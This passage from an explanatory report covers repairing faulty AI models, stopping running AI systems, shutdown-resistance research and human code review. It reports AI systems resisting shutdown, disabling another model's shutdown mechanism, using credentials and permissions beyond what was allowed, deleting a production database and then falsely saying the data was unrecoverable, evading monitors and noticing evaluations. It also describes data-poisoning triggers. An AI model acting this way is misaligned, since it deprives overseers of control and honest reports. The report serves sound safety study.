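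Making many edits can also severely damage a model's other abilities. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 successive edits with each of five combinations of model and method. Three of the five did no better than guessing afterwards on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, although tests of the edits still showed 100% success. The decline can be sudden. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026), general abilities held steady through the early rounds of editing and collapsed after the tenth round.

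Newer methods avoid some of this damage. According to *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026), methods that ignore earlier edits damaged a model's language understanding within a few hundred edits. Methods designed to match the result of making all the edits in one batch preserved it through 10,000 edits.

### Unlearning

Unlearning is meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data, such as private records. A common method reverses the usual training on the unwanted data, so that the model becomes less likely to reproduce it, and trains normally on other data to preserve its other abilities. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) defines exact unlearning as producing a model that nobody could distinguish from one retrained without the data. The paper calls this infeasible for large language models, so developers use approximations.

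Recent tests suggest that most approximate unlearning methods hide knowledge without removing it. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) applied six methods to a 6-billion-weight model that scored 78.9% on the material it was supposed to forget. The harshest setting cut that score to 58.2%, but also cut the score on material the model was supposed to keep from 65.5% to 49.5%. After the researchers fine-tuned the models once on the forgotten material, the score on that material returned to about 77% for two of the methods.

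That test alone can't show that the knowledge survived, because the model might have learned the material again. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) addressed this with a control in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to copy the English model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically. When they trained both on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster, so its weights still held knowledge that its outputs had not shown.

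Hidden knowledge can also return by accident. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless data can restore forgotten content. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites a 2024 test in which further training recovered more than 88% of what models had supposedly unlearned.

Lasting removal takes more computing. Lee and colleagues trained a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate the unlearned one. The new model learned the wanted behaviour but little of the hidden knowledge. A version that needs less computing starts from a copy of the unlearned model, partly scrambled with random noise. At its strongest setting, this produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained on filtered data, using 60–80% of the computing. These results come mainly from small models and simple tasks.

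Developers can also prepare before training to remove knowledge from a model later. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to confine chosen knowledge to designated weights. Removing knowledge this way withstood later fine-tuning better than ordinary unlearning did, but the method makes training less efficient.

### Retraining from an earlier checkpoint

Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, during training. If bad data causes a fault, they can return to a checkpoint from before that data was used, correct the data and repeat the rest of the training. This may take days if the data was used only in a short final stage, but if it was used near the beginning, they have to repeat almost everything. The new run may also change behaviours unrelated to the fault, so they have to repeat every evaluation.

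Sometimes an earlier checkpoint is good enough to use as it is. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), models learned their new task before they became misaligned. Stopping fine-tuning earlier avoided the misalignment in most cases and kept over 90% of the task performance.

Epifano found that correcting bad examples before retraining reduced misalignment more than deleting them. Deleting a quarter of the bad medical answers lowered the misalignment rate only from 28.5% to 26.8%, while correcting the same answers lowered it to 19.5%. When half of the bad answers were treated, deleting them lowered the rate to 26.3% and correcting them lowered it to 14.1%.

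Adding good data without removing the bad can make a model's behaviour worse. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on answers that gamed a grading rule, under a system prompt that asked for such answers. Under that prompt, the model gave misaligned answers to other questions 6.7% of the time, about the same as before training. When 80% of the training examples were instead good answers under a normal prompt, the rate under the gaming prompt rose to 15.7%. The researchers suggest that the contrast lets the model link the bad behaviour to that prompt.

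### How to test a repair

The first test repeats the situation that caused the original failure many times, with the model writing freely, because a few good answers prove little. If a repaired chatbot still gave the unsafe dose in 0.41% of answers, a test of 100 answers would have a 66% chance of missing it. By the 3/n rule for canary releases, developers need about 3,000 answers without a failure to conclude that the rate is probably below 0.1%.

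Testers should next try paraphrases and changes of setting, such as asking the chatbot about a child's dose or asking it to put the dose in a table. They should also write prompts that share features with the bad training data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which contained poison, and all the poisoned recipes were for fish dishes. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

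Testers also need to check unrelated abilities, and multiple-choice exams are not enough. In Epifano's experiments, all the models scored within one point of the original on medical exams, but the judged quality of their written answers varied by more than 50 points. Anand found that 1,000 edits by a cautious method left a model's MMLU score unchanged. But the edits reduced its accuracy on unedited facts from 59.2% to 47.1% when it had to answer from a mix of correct, outdated and misleading documents.

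The last test is further training. Developers fine-tune one copy of the repaired model on harmless data and another on a small sample of the bad data, then repeat the earlier tests. For comparison, they should give the same training to a similar model that never had the fault. If the fault appears faster in the repaired model than in the comparison model, the repair has only hidden it. Epifano did not run this test, so it is unclear how long the reduction to 2.4% would last.

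Internal measurements can warn of problems that a model's answers don't show. When only 5% of the training data was bad, Wang and colleagues found no misaligned answers, but the "toxic persona" activity had already risen.

### Copies that a repair cannot reach

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, and releasing a corrected version does not change those copies. The developer can ask websites to remove the faulty weights, but it can't find or delete every private copy. It also can't make people who run the weights themselves keep its system prompt or filters. People who download the corrected version can fine-tune it too, which may undo a repair that only hid the fault.

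Repairing a model also leaves any versions already fine-tuned from it unchanged. A hospital that adapted the faulty chatbot to its own records has a separate set of weights, which may still contain the unsafe dose. To benefit from the repair, the hospital would have to fine-tune the corrected model on its records and test the result again.

A fault can also pass to models trained on the faulty model's outputs, even when the outputs look harmless. Clarke and colleagues told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They kept only lists of whole numbers, so a developer who read every list would see no German. Another copy of the original model, trained on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added to the training data 100,000 lists that the model had written without the German instruction, the trained copy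 answered in German 72% of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael, and never in the comparison prompts. This transfer requires both models to start from the same weights, which is common when developers build on the same open model.

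## How can a running AI system be stopped, and might it resist?

Repairing a trained model can take days or months, so operators may need to stop the system in the meantime. They can stop anything from a single action to the computers that run the model. A narrow stop disrupts fewer people, but it works only if operators know where the fault is.

### Six levels of stopping

Suppose an online shop has an AI agent that answers complaints and pays refunds, and the agent starts refunding orders that customers have kept. The table shows six ways to stop it. The speeds are rough estimates for a well-prepared operator.

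| What stops | Who can act | Speed | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action, such as a refund | A filter, the harness, or a person who refuses approval | Before the action runs | Any step that depends on it |
| One agent session | The user, the shop's staff or an automatic monitor | Seconds, once someone notices | Unfinished work in that session |
| The agent's credentials | Whoever manages the accounts it uses | Seconds to an hour | Every program that shares those credentials |
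| One feature, such as all automatic refunds | The developer, through a feature flag | Minutes | Correct refunds as well as wrong ones |
| The whole model | The company that runs it | Minutes to hours | Every product that relies on it |
| The computers | The data centre or cloud company | Minutes for one machine, longer across sites | Everything else on them, possibly including logs and monitors |

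Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can be blocked from taking a single action and still work on the rest of its task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, describes a second model that checks certain commands before they run. If this model judges a command unsafe, it blocks the command and instructs the agent not to try anything similar.

OpenAI monitors all of Astra's work with tools inside the company and pages staff who can stop a session. But ending a session may not stop everything it started. In a simulation of Astra's work at OpenAI, a user asked for an hourly helper to fix failing code checks, and the model scheduled one with far broader permissions than the job required. Such a helper would keep running after the original session ended, so operators need a record of every program and scheduled job that an agent starts.

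Credentials are the keys and passwords that give an agent access to other systems. If the shop cancels them, the agent can keep running but can't pay anyone. Cancelling them works even when the agent ignores a stop command, provided it has no other credentials. In another run of OpenAI's simulation, Astra found a secret key belonging to a different service and used it without permission. Cancelling Astra's own credentials would have left that key working. Each agent should therefore have its own credentials, and operators should keep all others out of its reach.

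A stop can also be much broader than its purpose requires. According to an Anthropic statement quoted by Willison (2026), the US government ordered the company in June 2026 to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers, while its other models stayed available. A later notice, also reproduced by Willison, says that the government lifted the restriction on June 30 and that Anthropic planned to start restoring access the next day. A company that could check which customers an order covered might have been able to keep serving the rest.

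Even shutting down a company's computers does not stop copies of published weights on other people's machines.

### Stopping safely

A safe stopping state is one a system can remain in without causing further harm. For a train, it may be standing still on the track. An aircraft has to land first, and a driverless car should leave the traffic lane if it can. Software needs one too. The refund agent should finish or cancel the payment it is making, record what it has done, accept no new complaints, and pass the open ones to staff.

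An abrupt stop can interrupt the agent between sending a refund and recording it, so that the agent sends the refund again after a restart. A stop can also harm people who rely on the service, for instance if a hospital loses the system that warns nurses about dangerous drug combinations.

Operators need two kinds of stop. A graceful stop gives the system a fixed time, perhaps 30 seconds, to reach a safe state, then shuts it down. An immediate stop skips the wait and suits cases where each extra second of running would do more harm than leaving a step half-finished. Staff should know beforehand who is authorized to choose between them.

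Permissions that expire unless renewed can stop an agent without a command. The shop might give its agent permission to pay refunds for ten minutes at a time. A separate program checks the agent's recent payments and renews the permission if they look normal. If the checks fail, or the program loses contact with the agent, the permission runs out. After either failure, the agent could keep paying refunds for ten minutes at most, and for five on average if contact fails at a random moment.

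Such a delay is too long for some faults, such as the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds. Shorter permissions limit the damage further but make the agent more dependent on the program that renews them. With one-minute permissions, a two-minute failure of that program would stop every agent in the shop. The agent must also be unable to renew its own permission, or the time limit offers no protection.

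### Making an agent's actions reversible

A stop prevents further actions but does not reverse earlier ones. Developers can make many actions reversible if they prepare before the agent acts.

A **preview** shows the effect of an action without carrying it out. Before the agent deletes old customer records, the harness could list the 1,200 records that match the agent's command, and a person could notice that half of them are current. Once the person approves a corrected list, the harness should delete exactly those records rather than run the search again, because the results may have changed.

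A **snapshot** is a copy of the data from just before the action. Restoring it also removes any correct changes made since then. The agent must not be able to delete the snapshot.

**Delayed commitment** leaves time to cancel an action. The harness can hold an email for ten minutes before sending it, or move deleted files to a folder that it empties after 30 days. The delay helps only if someone or something checks the waiting actions.

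A **compensating action** offsets an earlier action that can't be reversed directly. Suppose the agent reserves a replacement item, charges the customer for the price difference, and then fails to book a courier. The harness works backwards, refunding the charge and then releasing the item. Developers have to write these steps in advance and make them safe to repeat, because a compensating action can fail halfway too. Compensation may also be incomplete, for example if the bank keeps a fee.

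Requiring approval first can prevent the need for any of these. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests. Adding a written policy on when to ask the user first reduced that rate to 7.4%, and reduced Astra's from 6.8% to 4.3%. The models still sometimes failed to follow the policy because it is only an instruction. A harness that holds every payment until a person approves it does not depend on the model following instructions.

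### Replit: a false statement about recovery

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing, but it deleted the production database, which held the application's live data.

According to Lemkin's posts, reproduced by LatestLY, the agent then told him that Replit's rollback function did not cover databases and that every version of his database was gone. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. Fortune (2025) reports that he thought the agent had either made up its answer or been unaware of the recovery options. The Stack quotes a description of Replit's rollback that explicitly includes database changes.

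If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have abandoned data he could still recover. An agent's account of its own mistake comes from the same model that made the mistake, and it may not be based on the state of the backups. Operators should check the backup system directly, and they should find out what it covers before they need it.

The code freeze failed because it was an instruction to an agent that still had permission to change the database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said such a deletion "should never be possible". The company began separating development and production databases automatically, improved its rollback function, and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Vanlightly, a software engineer, describes another case from a few days later in which Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted a user's files.

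Newer models fail less often in tests of such situations. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, by hugobowne, summarises results from Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. In a test of destructive actions on production systems, that model failed 0.8% of the time, compared with 8.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. A rate of 0.8% would still mean eight failures in every 1,000 similar situations, so snapshots and restricted permissions remain necessary.

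### Waymo: stopping one function

According to Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026), California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless taxis from the state's freeways on November 11, 2026, citing an "imminent hazard" after cars repeatedly entered active construction zones. Campbell's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that one car had also tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic.

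Waymo responded by pausing freeway rides throughout the United States. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The cars continued to use ordinary streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

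This partial stop took the cars off the roads where the fault was most dangerous, and Waymo could do it before finding a repair. A full stop would have sent all its passengers back to human drivers. Sataua reports Waymo's finding that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, over more than 270 million miles. If that is right, a full stop could have caused more injuries than it prevented. But the figure comes from Waymo and covers its driving in general, so it is weak evidence about the safety of its cars near freeway construction.

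### GPT-4o: users who depend on a model

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o and several other ChatGPT models with GPT-5. Willison (2025) pointed out that there was no notice period, and that each consumer account lost the old models as soon as it received GPT-5. Users protested, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised to bring GPT-4o back. By August 12 it was available to all paying users by default, and Altman had promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

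Some users relied on GPT-4o for their work, and others had become emotionally attached to it. *OpenAI to stop removing older models after 4o user outcry* (Gülen, 2025) reports that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had not expected such strong attachment. Futurism quotes Altman as admitting that suddenly removing models people depended on for their work "was a mistake".

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, after 15 days' notice. OpenAI (2026) said it had earlier restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as generating creative ideas. The retirement did not affect businesses that used GPT-4o through their own software at the time. Some users still objected, and a live podcast with Altman received thousands of messages about the model (Fortune, 2026).

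The 2025 removal was a product decision, but a company making an urgent safety stop would face similar pressure. It may hesitate to withdraw a harmful model if it expects an outcry, or may restore the model too soon. It can reduce that pressure by having a tested substitute ready and letting users take their saved work with them. Long notice also helps when a retirement is planned, but an emergency leaves no time for it.

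### The off-switch game

A system might also have its own reason to avoid being stopped, because almost any task requires it to keep running until the task is complete. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Even if survival is not a goal in itself, a system could still disable its off switch to finish its work.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied this problem mathematically. In their game, a robot tries to do what is valuable to a human but is unsure what that is. It is considering an action and has three choices:

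1. It can take the action at once, bypassing the human.
2. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
3. It can defer by proposing the action and waiting. The human then either allows the action or switches the robot off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Taking it has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If the robot defers to a human who never makes a mistake, the human allows the action when it is good and switches the robot off when it is bad. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, so it is the best choice.

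Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision at rate e, whether the action is good or bad. The robot gets the +10 only when the human correctly allows a good action, and the −20 when the human wrongly allows a bad one:

value of deferring = 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 20 = 6 − 14e

Deferring remains the best choice while e is below 6/14, or about 43%. Above that, the robot does better by switching itself off. The next table repeats the calculation for a robot that is more confident in the action.

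| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a faultless human | Human error rate below which deferring is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | None |

A robot that is certain its action is good gains nothing by deferring to a human, and loses if the human makes any mistakes. This makes misplaced confidence dangerous. A robot that is 99% confident would bypass a human who is wrong 5% of the time, even if its confidence came from a fault in its training.

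Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a normal curve:

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Δ is how much better deferring is than the robot's next best choice. μ is the robot's average estimate of the action's value, and σ² is the variance of that estimate, which measures the robot's uncertainty. E[π′] is the average rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow an action as its value rises. Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. If the human pressed the switch at random, E[π′] would be zero and the robot would have no reason to defer.

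Sometimes a robot should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. But an overconfident system could apply the same reasoning to competent adults. Making the robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies would strengthen its incentive to defer but make it less useful, especially when it has many possible actions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise finds that too much uncertainty makes a robot defer so often that it is inefficient.

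The result also depends on a simple game in which the robot makes one decision and can learn more only from the human's response. If it could learn the action's value another way, it might disable the switch, collect the information, and decide for itself. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models the communication between the two players in more detail and finds that the human has no incentive to lie to the robot. Neither version shows how to give a large language model this kind of uncertainty. Developers train such models on text and reward signals and do not program in an explicit estimate of what people value.

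### Indifference and safe interruptibility

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues proposed a different approach in *Corrigibility* (2015). Thorstad lists their four requirements for a corrigible system in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). Such a system must tolerate or assist attempts to change it or turn it off, must not deceive or manipulate its programmers, must tend to repair broken safety measures, and must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it develops.

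The utility-indifference proposal changes the system's score so that it has nothing to gain by preventing a shutdown. Suppose a robot expects 10 points if it finishes its task and 0 if someone presses its shutdown button. The designers add 10 points to the shutdown outcome. In general, they add the difference between the robot's expected score if nobody presses the button and its expected score if somebody does.

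The main objection is that an indifferent robot has no reason to keep its switch working. It gets no points for repairing a broken switch, so it fails the third requirement for corrigibility. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this method can at best make the robot indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off. A small error in the added points could make the robot prefer one or the other.

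Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) deals with systems that learn from repeated interruptions. Suppose a robot earns rewards for carrying boxes in from a yard, and staff switch it off whenever it rains. The robot may learn that going into the yard earns little and start to avoid it. A robot that could predict or influence the interruptions might learn to prevent them.

Safe interruptibility means that interruptions do not change what the system eventually learns to do. Off-policy learning methods make this possible because they estimate the value of an action by assuming that the system will make the best available choice afterwards, even if someone switched it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that such a method can learn the best behaviour for its reward as if nobody had interfered, provided there are limits on how often interruptions occur.

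The weakness of safe interruptibility is that the robot learns nothing from being stopped. If staff stopped it because its reward was wrong, it would return to the same behaviour. In the off-switch game, by contrast, the robot treats the human's decision as evidence about what is valuable. Safe interruptibility also concerns what a system learns over time, and provides no guarantee about a system that already understands its switch and plans around it.

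Later work disagrees about how hard the problem is. Thorstad describes a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which shows that, under six assumptions about its preferences, an agent will reliably try to stop people from pressing its shutdown button if it expects a better outcome by continuing to run. One assumption is that the agent cares only about outcomes and is indifferent to whether it tampered with the button. Thorstad replies that an agent that respects human wishes would not be indifferent once a person has asked it to shut down. The request is also evidence that continuing may be harmful. Much therefore depends on whether developers can reliably train agents to respect human wishes.

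Thorstad also criticises a method that trains agents to have no preference between running for longer and shorter periods. In one grid game, an agent can collect more coins by lengthening the game from two steps to five. An ordinary agent usually does so, while an agent trained with this method chooses each length about half the time. It would do the same however many coins the longer game offered, so the lost performance has no upper limit.

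### Tests of shutdown resistance

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, began reporting tests of real models in 2025. The full study, which Thorstad summarises, covered 13 models. Each model had a list of maths problems to solve. Partway through, it received a warning that its next request for a problem would shut it down. The researchers counted the model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

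OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the models were told to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told to comply even if shutdown interfered with the task. Its rate fell to 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

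Google DeepMind researchers argued in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* that unclear instructions could explain much of this behaviour. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar environment, with 1,000 runs for each version.

| What the model was dealing with | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| A shutdown warning during an unfinished maths task | 7% |
| The same, with an earlier instruction to comply with shutdown | 84% |
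| A clear statement that shutdown takes priority, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, plus a statement that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| A shutdown request after the task was complete | 100% |

Gemini's 7% counts only the runs in which it complied immediately. Google DeepMind treated everything else as a failure, including attempts to submit the answers early, whereas Palisade counted only successful resistance. The other 93% of Gemini's runs were therefore not necessarily all sabotage. The clearer instructions also worked for o3 and o4-mini, with no resistance in 500 runs. By the 3/n rule used for canary releases, the true rates could still be as high as 0.3% for Gemini and 0.6% for the OpenAI models.

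These results are good evidence that the models were trying to finish a task and did not know which instruction took priority. A strong drive to survive should have produced some resistance when the model was told it would be wiped and replaced. However, the models may not have believed the threat. In 33% of the original runs where Gemini did not comply immediately, it considered in its written reasoning whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge. Google DeepMind also did not test Grok 4, the model for which Palisade's instructions had worked least well.

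A critic who commented on the Google DeepMind post argued that the explanation did not remove the concern. A model that avoids shutdown to finish its task is following exactly the reasoning that worries safety researchers, the critic said, and clear instructions only outweigh that reasoning for now. Another commenter replied that protecting one assigned task is different from a general tendency towards self-preservation, and that the tests gave little evidence of such a tendency. In either case, the system may keep running after an operator tries to stop it, so the stop should not depend on the model's cooperation.

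Thorstad adds that the study tested only one task, and continuing that task did no significant harm. The study therefore offers little evidence about whether a model would resist being stopped when continuing would cause a catastrophe.

A later experiment is harder to explain by competing instructions. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz tested whether models would protect other AI models from shutdown. In some runs, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of a model it had a history of friendly interaction with. Dawn Song, one of the researchers, told Fortune that the prompts did not stress the importance of completing the task. A separate Google DeepMind study had found that scheming for self-preservation almost disappeared when prompts lacked that emphasis. Both studies used artificial situations, so neither measures how often such behavior occurs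 in ordinary use.

### Findings from 2026 system cards

AI companies' 2026 system cards report how often models comply with blocks and warnings. A model that works around a block might also work around an attempt to stop it, though these tests do not measure resistance to shutdown directly.

OpenAI tested how its models responded when the second model in Codex blocked a command. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the decision in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying something similar. GPT-6 Astra never did. When the barrier was a warning or an access error in the environment, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations had low stakes, and OpenAI ran the tests without its usual safeguards.

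As in the shutdown tests, clearer instructions removed most of the bad behaviour but not all of it in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which OpenAI's card also reports. Astra worked on difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulation that appeared to have internet access. The model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled it out.

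Anthropic reported in its September 2026 system card that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints. The company's internal monitoring still found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks. Sometimes it overstated what the user had authorised. These cases occurred during real work, so an artificial test can't explain them.

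Low rates of misbehaviour in tests are harder to interpret when models are aware of being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about how it would behave elsewhere, given this awareness and the short testing period.

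Misbehaviour can also go undetected, and staff can stop a misbehaving session only if a monitor alerts them. OpenAI's monitors read a model's actions and its written reasoning, but Astra's reasoning reveals misbehaviour less often than earlier models' reasoning does. When researchers instructed Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI expects many highly destructive actions to be obvious without the reasoning, but finds deliberate underperformance much harder to detect, because it can look like an honest mistake.

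## How does human code review work, and how much does it catch?

Rollback, repair and stopping all begin after a fault has reached users. Code review can catch faults earlier, but how well it works depends heavily on how reviewers read the code and what they look for. Inspection teams found 82% of all known errors in one program, while only 3% of reviewers in a later experiment noticed a particular security flaw.

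### From inspection meetings to pull requests

Modern code review descends from a formal meeting that Michael Fagan developed at IBM in the 1970s. Fagan had started in hardware, where engineers tried hard to find errors before production because an error in the finished silicon meant scrapping the parts. His 1976 paper *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* described a similar discipline for software.

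A Fagan inspection usually involved four people: the designer, the programmer who wrote the code, a tester, and a trained moderator, preferably from an unrelated project. Each first studied the material alone. At the meeting, one of them, usually the programmer, paraphrased it piece by piece while the others looked for errors. They recorded each error but did not discuss solutions, because Fagan believed a team worked best with one aim at a time. Afterwards the author fixed the errors and the moderator checked the fixes. If the author had reworked more than 5% of the material, the team inspected all of it again.

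Fagan measured success by the share of a program's errors that inspection found. Nobody knows the true number of errors, so he estimated it by adding the errors found later to those found by inspection. At the insurer Aetna, teams of three to five people inspected the design and code of a program with 4,439 statements and found 38 errors per thousand statements. Later testing found another 8 per thousand, and none appeared in six months of use, so inspection caught 38 of 46, or about 82%. In a systems-programming case, inspections found about two thirds of the errors reported during development.

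These figures are probably high. They leave out errors that nobody ever found, and they come from the method's inventor, who warned that IBM's results did not represent every situation. Inspecting systems code with a team of four also took a lot of labor, 90 to 100 person-hours in total.

Most organisations have since replaced Fagan's inspection meeting with software that lets authors and reviewers work at different times. This made it practical to review every change, but it removed the assigned roles, the preparation and the line-by-line reading. Pull request reviews may therefore not catch defects at the rates Fagan reported.

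### The steps of a modern review

The engineer who wants a coding assistant to read large files in pieces would go through roughly these steps:

1. The engineer opens a pull request and explains the change. The review software often shows removed lines in red and added lines in green.
2. Automated checks run the tests and look for known patterns of error.
3. The engineer or the software chooses reviewers. Many teams give each part of the code an owner, who must approve changes to it.
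4. The reviewers attach comments to particular lines. One might ask what happens when a file is empty.
5. The engineer answers the comments or uploads a revised version. Reviewers can then display only what has changed since they last looked, and the checks run again.
6. The reviewers approve the change once the engineer has dealt with their comments.
7. The engineer or the software merges the change into the shared code.

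*Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) studied this process at Google through 12 interviews, a survey with 44 respondents, and the records of about 9 million changes. A change needs an owner's approval and approval for "readability", which covers the company's conventions for writing code. One person can often give both. Google's software suggests the smallest group of reviewers who can give the required approvals, and favours people who recently worked on the same files.

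The median change at Google altered 24 lines, had one reviewer, and was reviewed in under four hours. More than 80% of changes needed at most one round of revision.

### How software enforces a second approver

A second-approver rule requires someone other than the author to approve a change. It is reliable only if the software blocks merges without that approval. *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2014) describes how this works in Gerrit, a widely used review tool. Reviewers give a change a positive or negative score, and a person or program that has tested it gives another. The team decides which scores are required, and Gerrit merges the change once it has them.

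The details of the rule matter. If an approval remains valid after the author edits the code again, the author can win approval for a harmless version and then add something else. SLSA's *Source*, part of a public standard for protecting software against tampering, closes this gap by requiring approval of the final version. It has four levels:

| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the code in a version control system |
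| 2 | Preserve a reliable history of who changed what, and when |
| 3 | Have the software continuously enforce the organisation's own rules |
| 4 | Have two trusted people agree to every change to protected code |

Even a well-designed review rule usually has exceptions. In an emergency, a team may let one engineer release a fix immediately and have it reviewed afterwards. This shortens the outage, but the fix, often written under pressure, is in use before anyone else has read it. A team can limit the risk by allowing unreviewed fixes only to restore an earlier version or switch off a function.

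Administrators can often override the rule or turn it off. SLSA lets them change security policies, but a lapse is visible because an organisation that suspends a control can claim continuous enforcement only from the first new version after the control returns. The standard also lets organisations exempt trusted programs, such as those that copy code between projects or update outside packages.

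Code review misses configuration changes when the settings are stored outside the reviewed code, such as in a web control panel. These changes can do as much harm as code changes, as CrowdStrike's faulty file did. Changes to system prompts can also escape review and do harm. In 2025, xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process to change the prompt of its chatbot, Grok.

### What reviewers find and what they miss

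*Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013) compared what Microsoft staff wanted from code review with what they got. Bacchelli and Bird observed and interviewed 17 developers, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and classified 570 review comments from 200 discussions.

Managers and programmers most often gave finding defects as their main reason for review (44% of each group). But only 78 of the 570 comments, or 14%, concerned defects, while 29% suggested improvements such as clearer or simpler code. Most of the defect comments concerned small logic errors, such as an unusual case the author had forgotten, and five concerned security.

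Similarly, all 44 respondents to the Google survey considered review valuable, but only 2 said the comments on their latest change had found a bug. Sadowski and colleagues report that Google originally introduced review mainly to make code understandable to other developers.

Neither study measured what share of bugs reviewers catch. If only three of the 44 changes at Google contained a bug, finding two would be a good result. To measure that share, researchers have to know which bugs are present, so they plant bugs in the code themselves.

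Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people, most of them professional developers, to review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays. Every version contained one of two security flaws, assigned at random, and an ordinary bug that appeared only in an unusual case. One security flaw was SQL injection, a well-known flaw that lets an attacker enter database commands through a form. The other was a missing check that let users gain an advantage by entering a negative number.

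In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) ran a similar experiment with 150 people and two other flaws. The code protected passwords with an outdated method that attackers can break, and it wrote sensitive data into an error message. Some participants received no special instructions, while others were told to look for security problems.

| Planted fault | Instructions | Reviewers who found it |
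|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bug in an unusual case | General review | 76 of 146 (52%) |
| SQL injection | General review | 52 of 80 (65%) |
| Missing check for negative numbers | General review | 14 of 66 (21%) |
| Outdated password protection | General review | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Outdated password protection | Look for security problems | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| Sensitive data in an error message | General review | 1 of 33 (3%) |
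| Sensitive data in an error message | Look for security problems | 19 of 41 (46%) |

A single instruction greatly increased detection, so many reviewers had the necessary knowledge but were not thinking about security. A security checklist brought no significant further improvement, even when the researchers tailored it to the flaws in the code. Lack of knowledge was also a problem. In the 2021 experiment, the researchers told participants that the code contained a security flaw and let those who had missed it look again, but 60 of the 146 never found it.

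These rates may not apply directly to everyday work. The participants were volunteers reading unfamiliar code, and in the 2022 experiment only 165 of the 522 people who opened the study completed it. Reviewers might do better on code they know, or worse when rushing.

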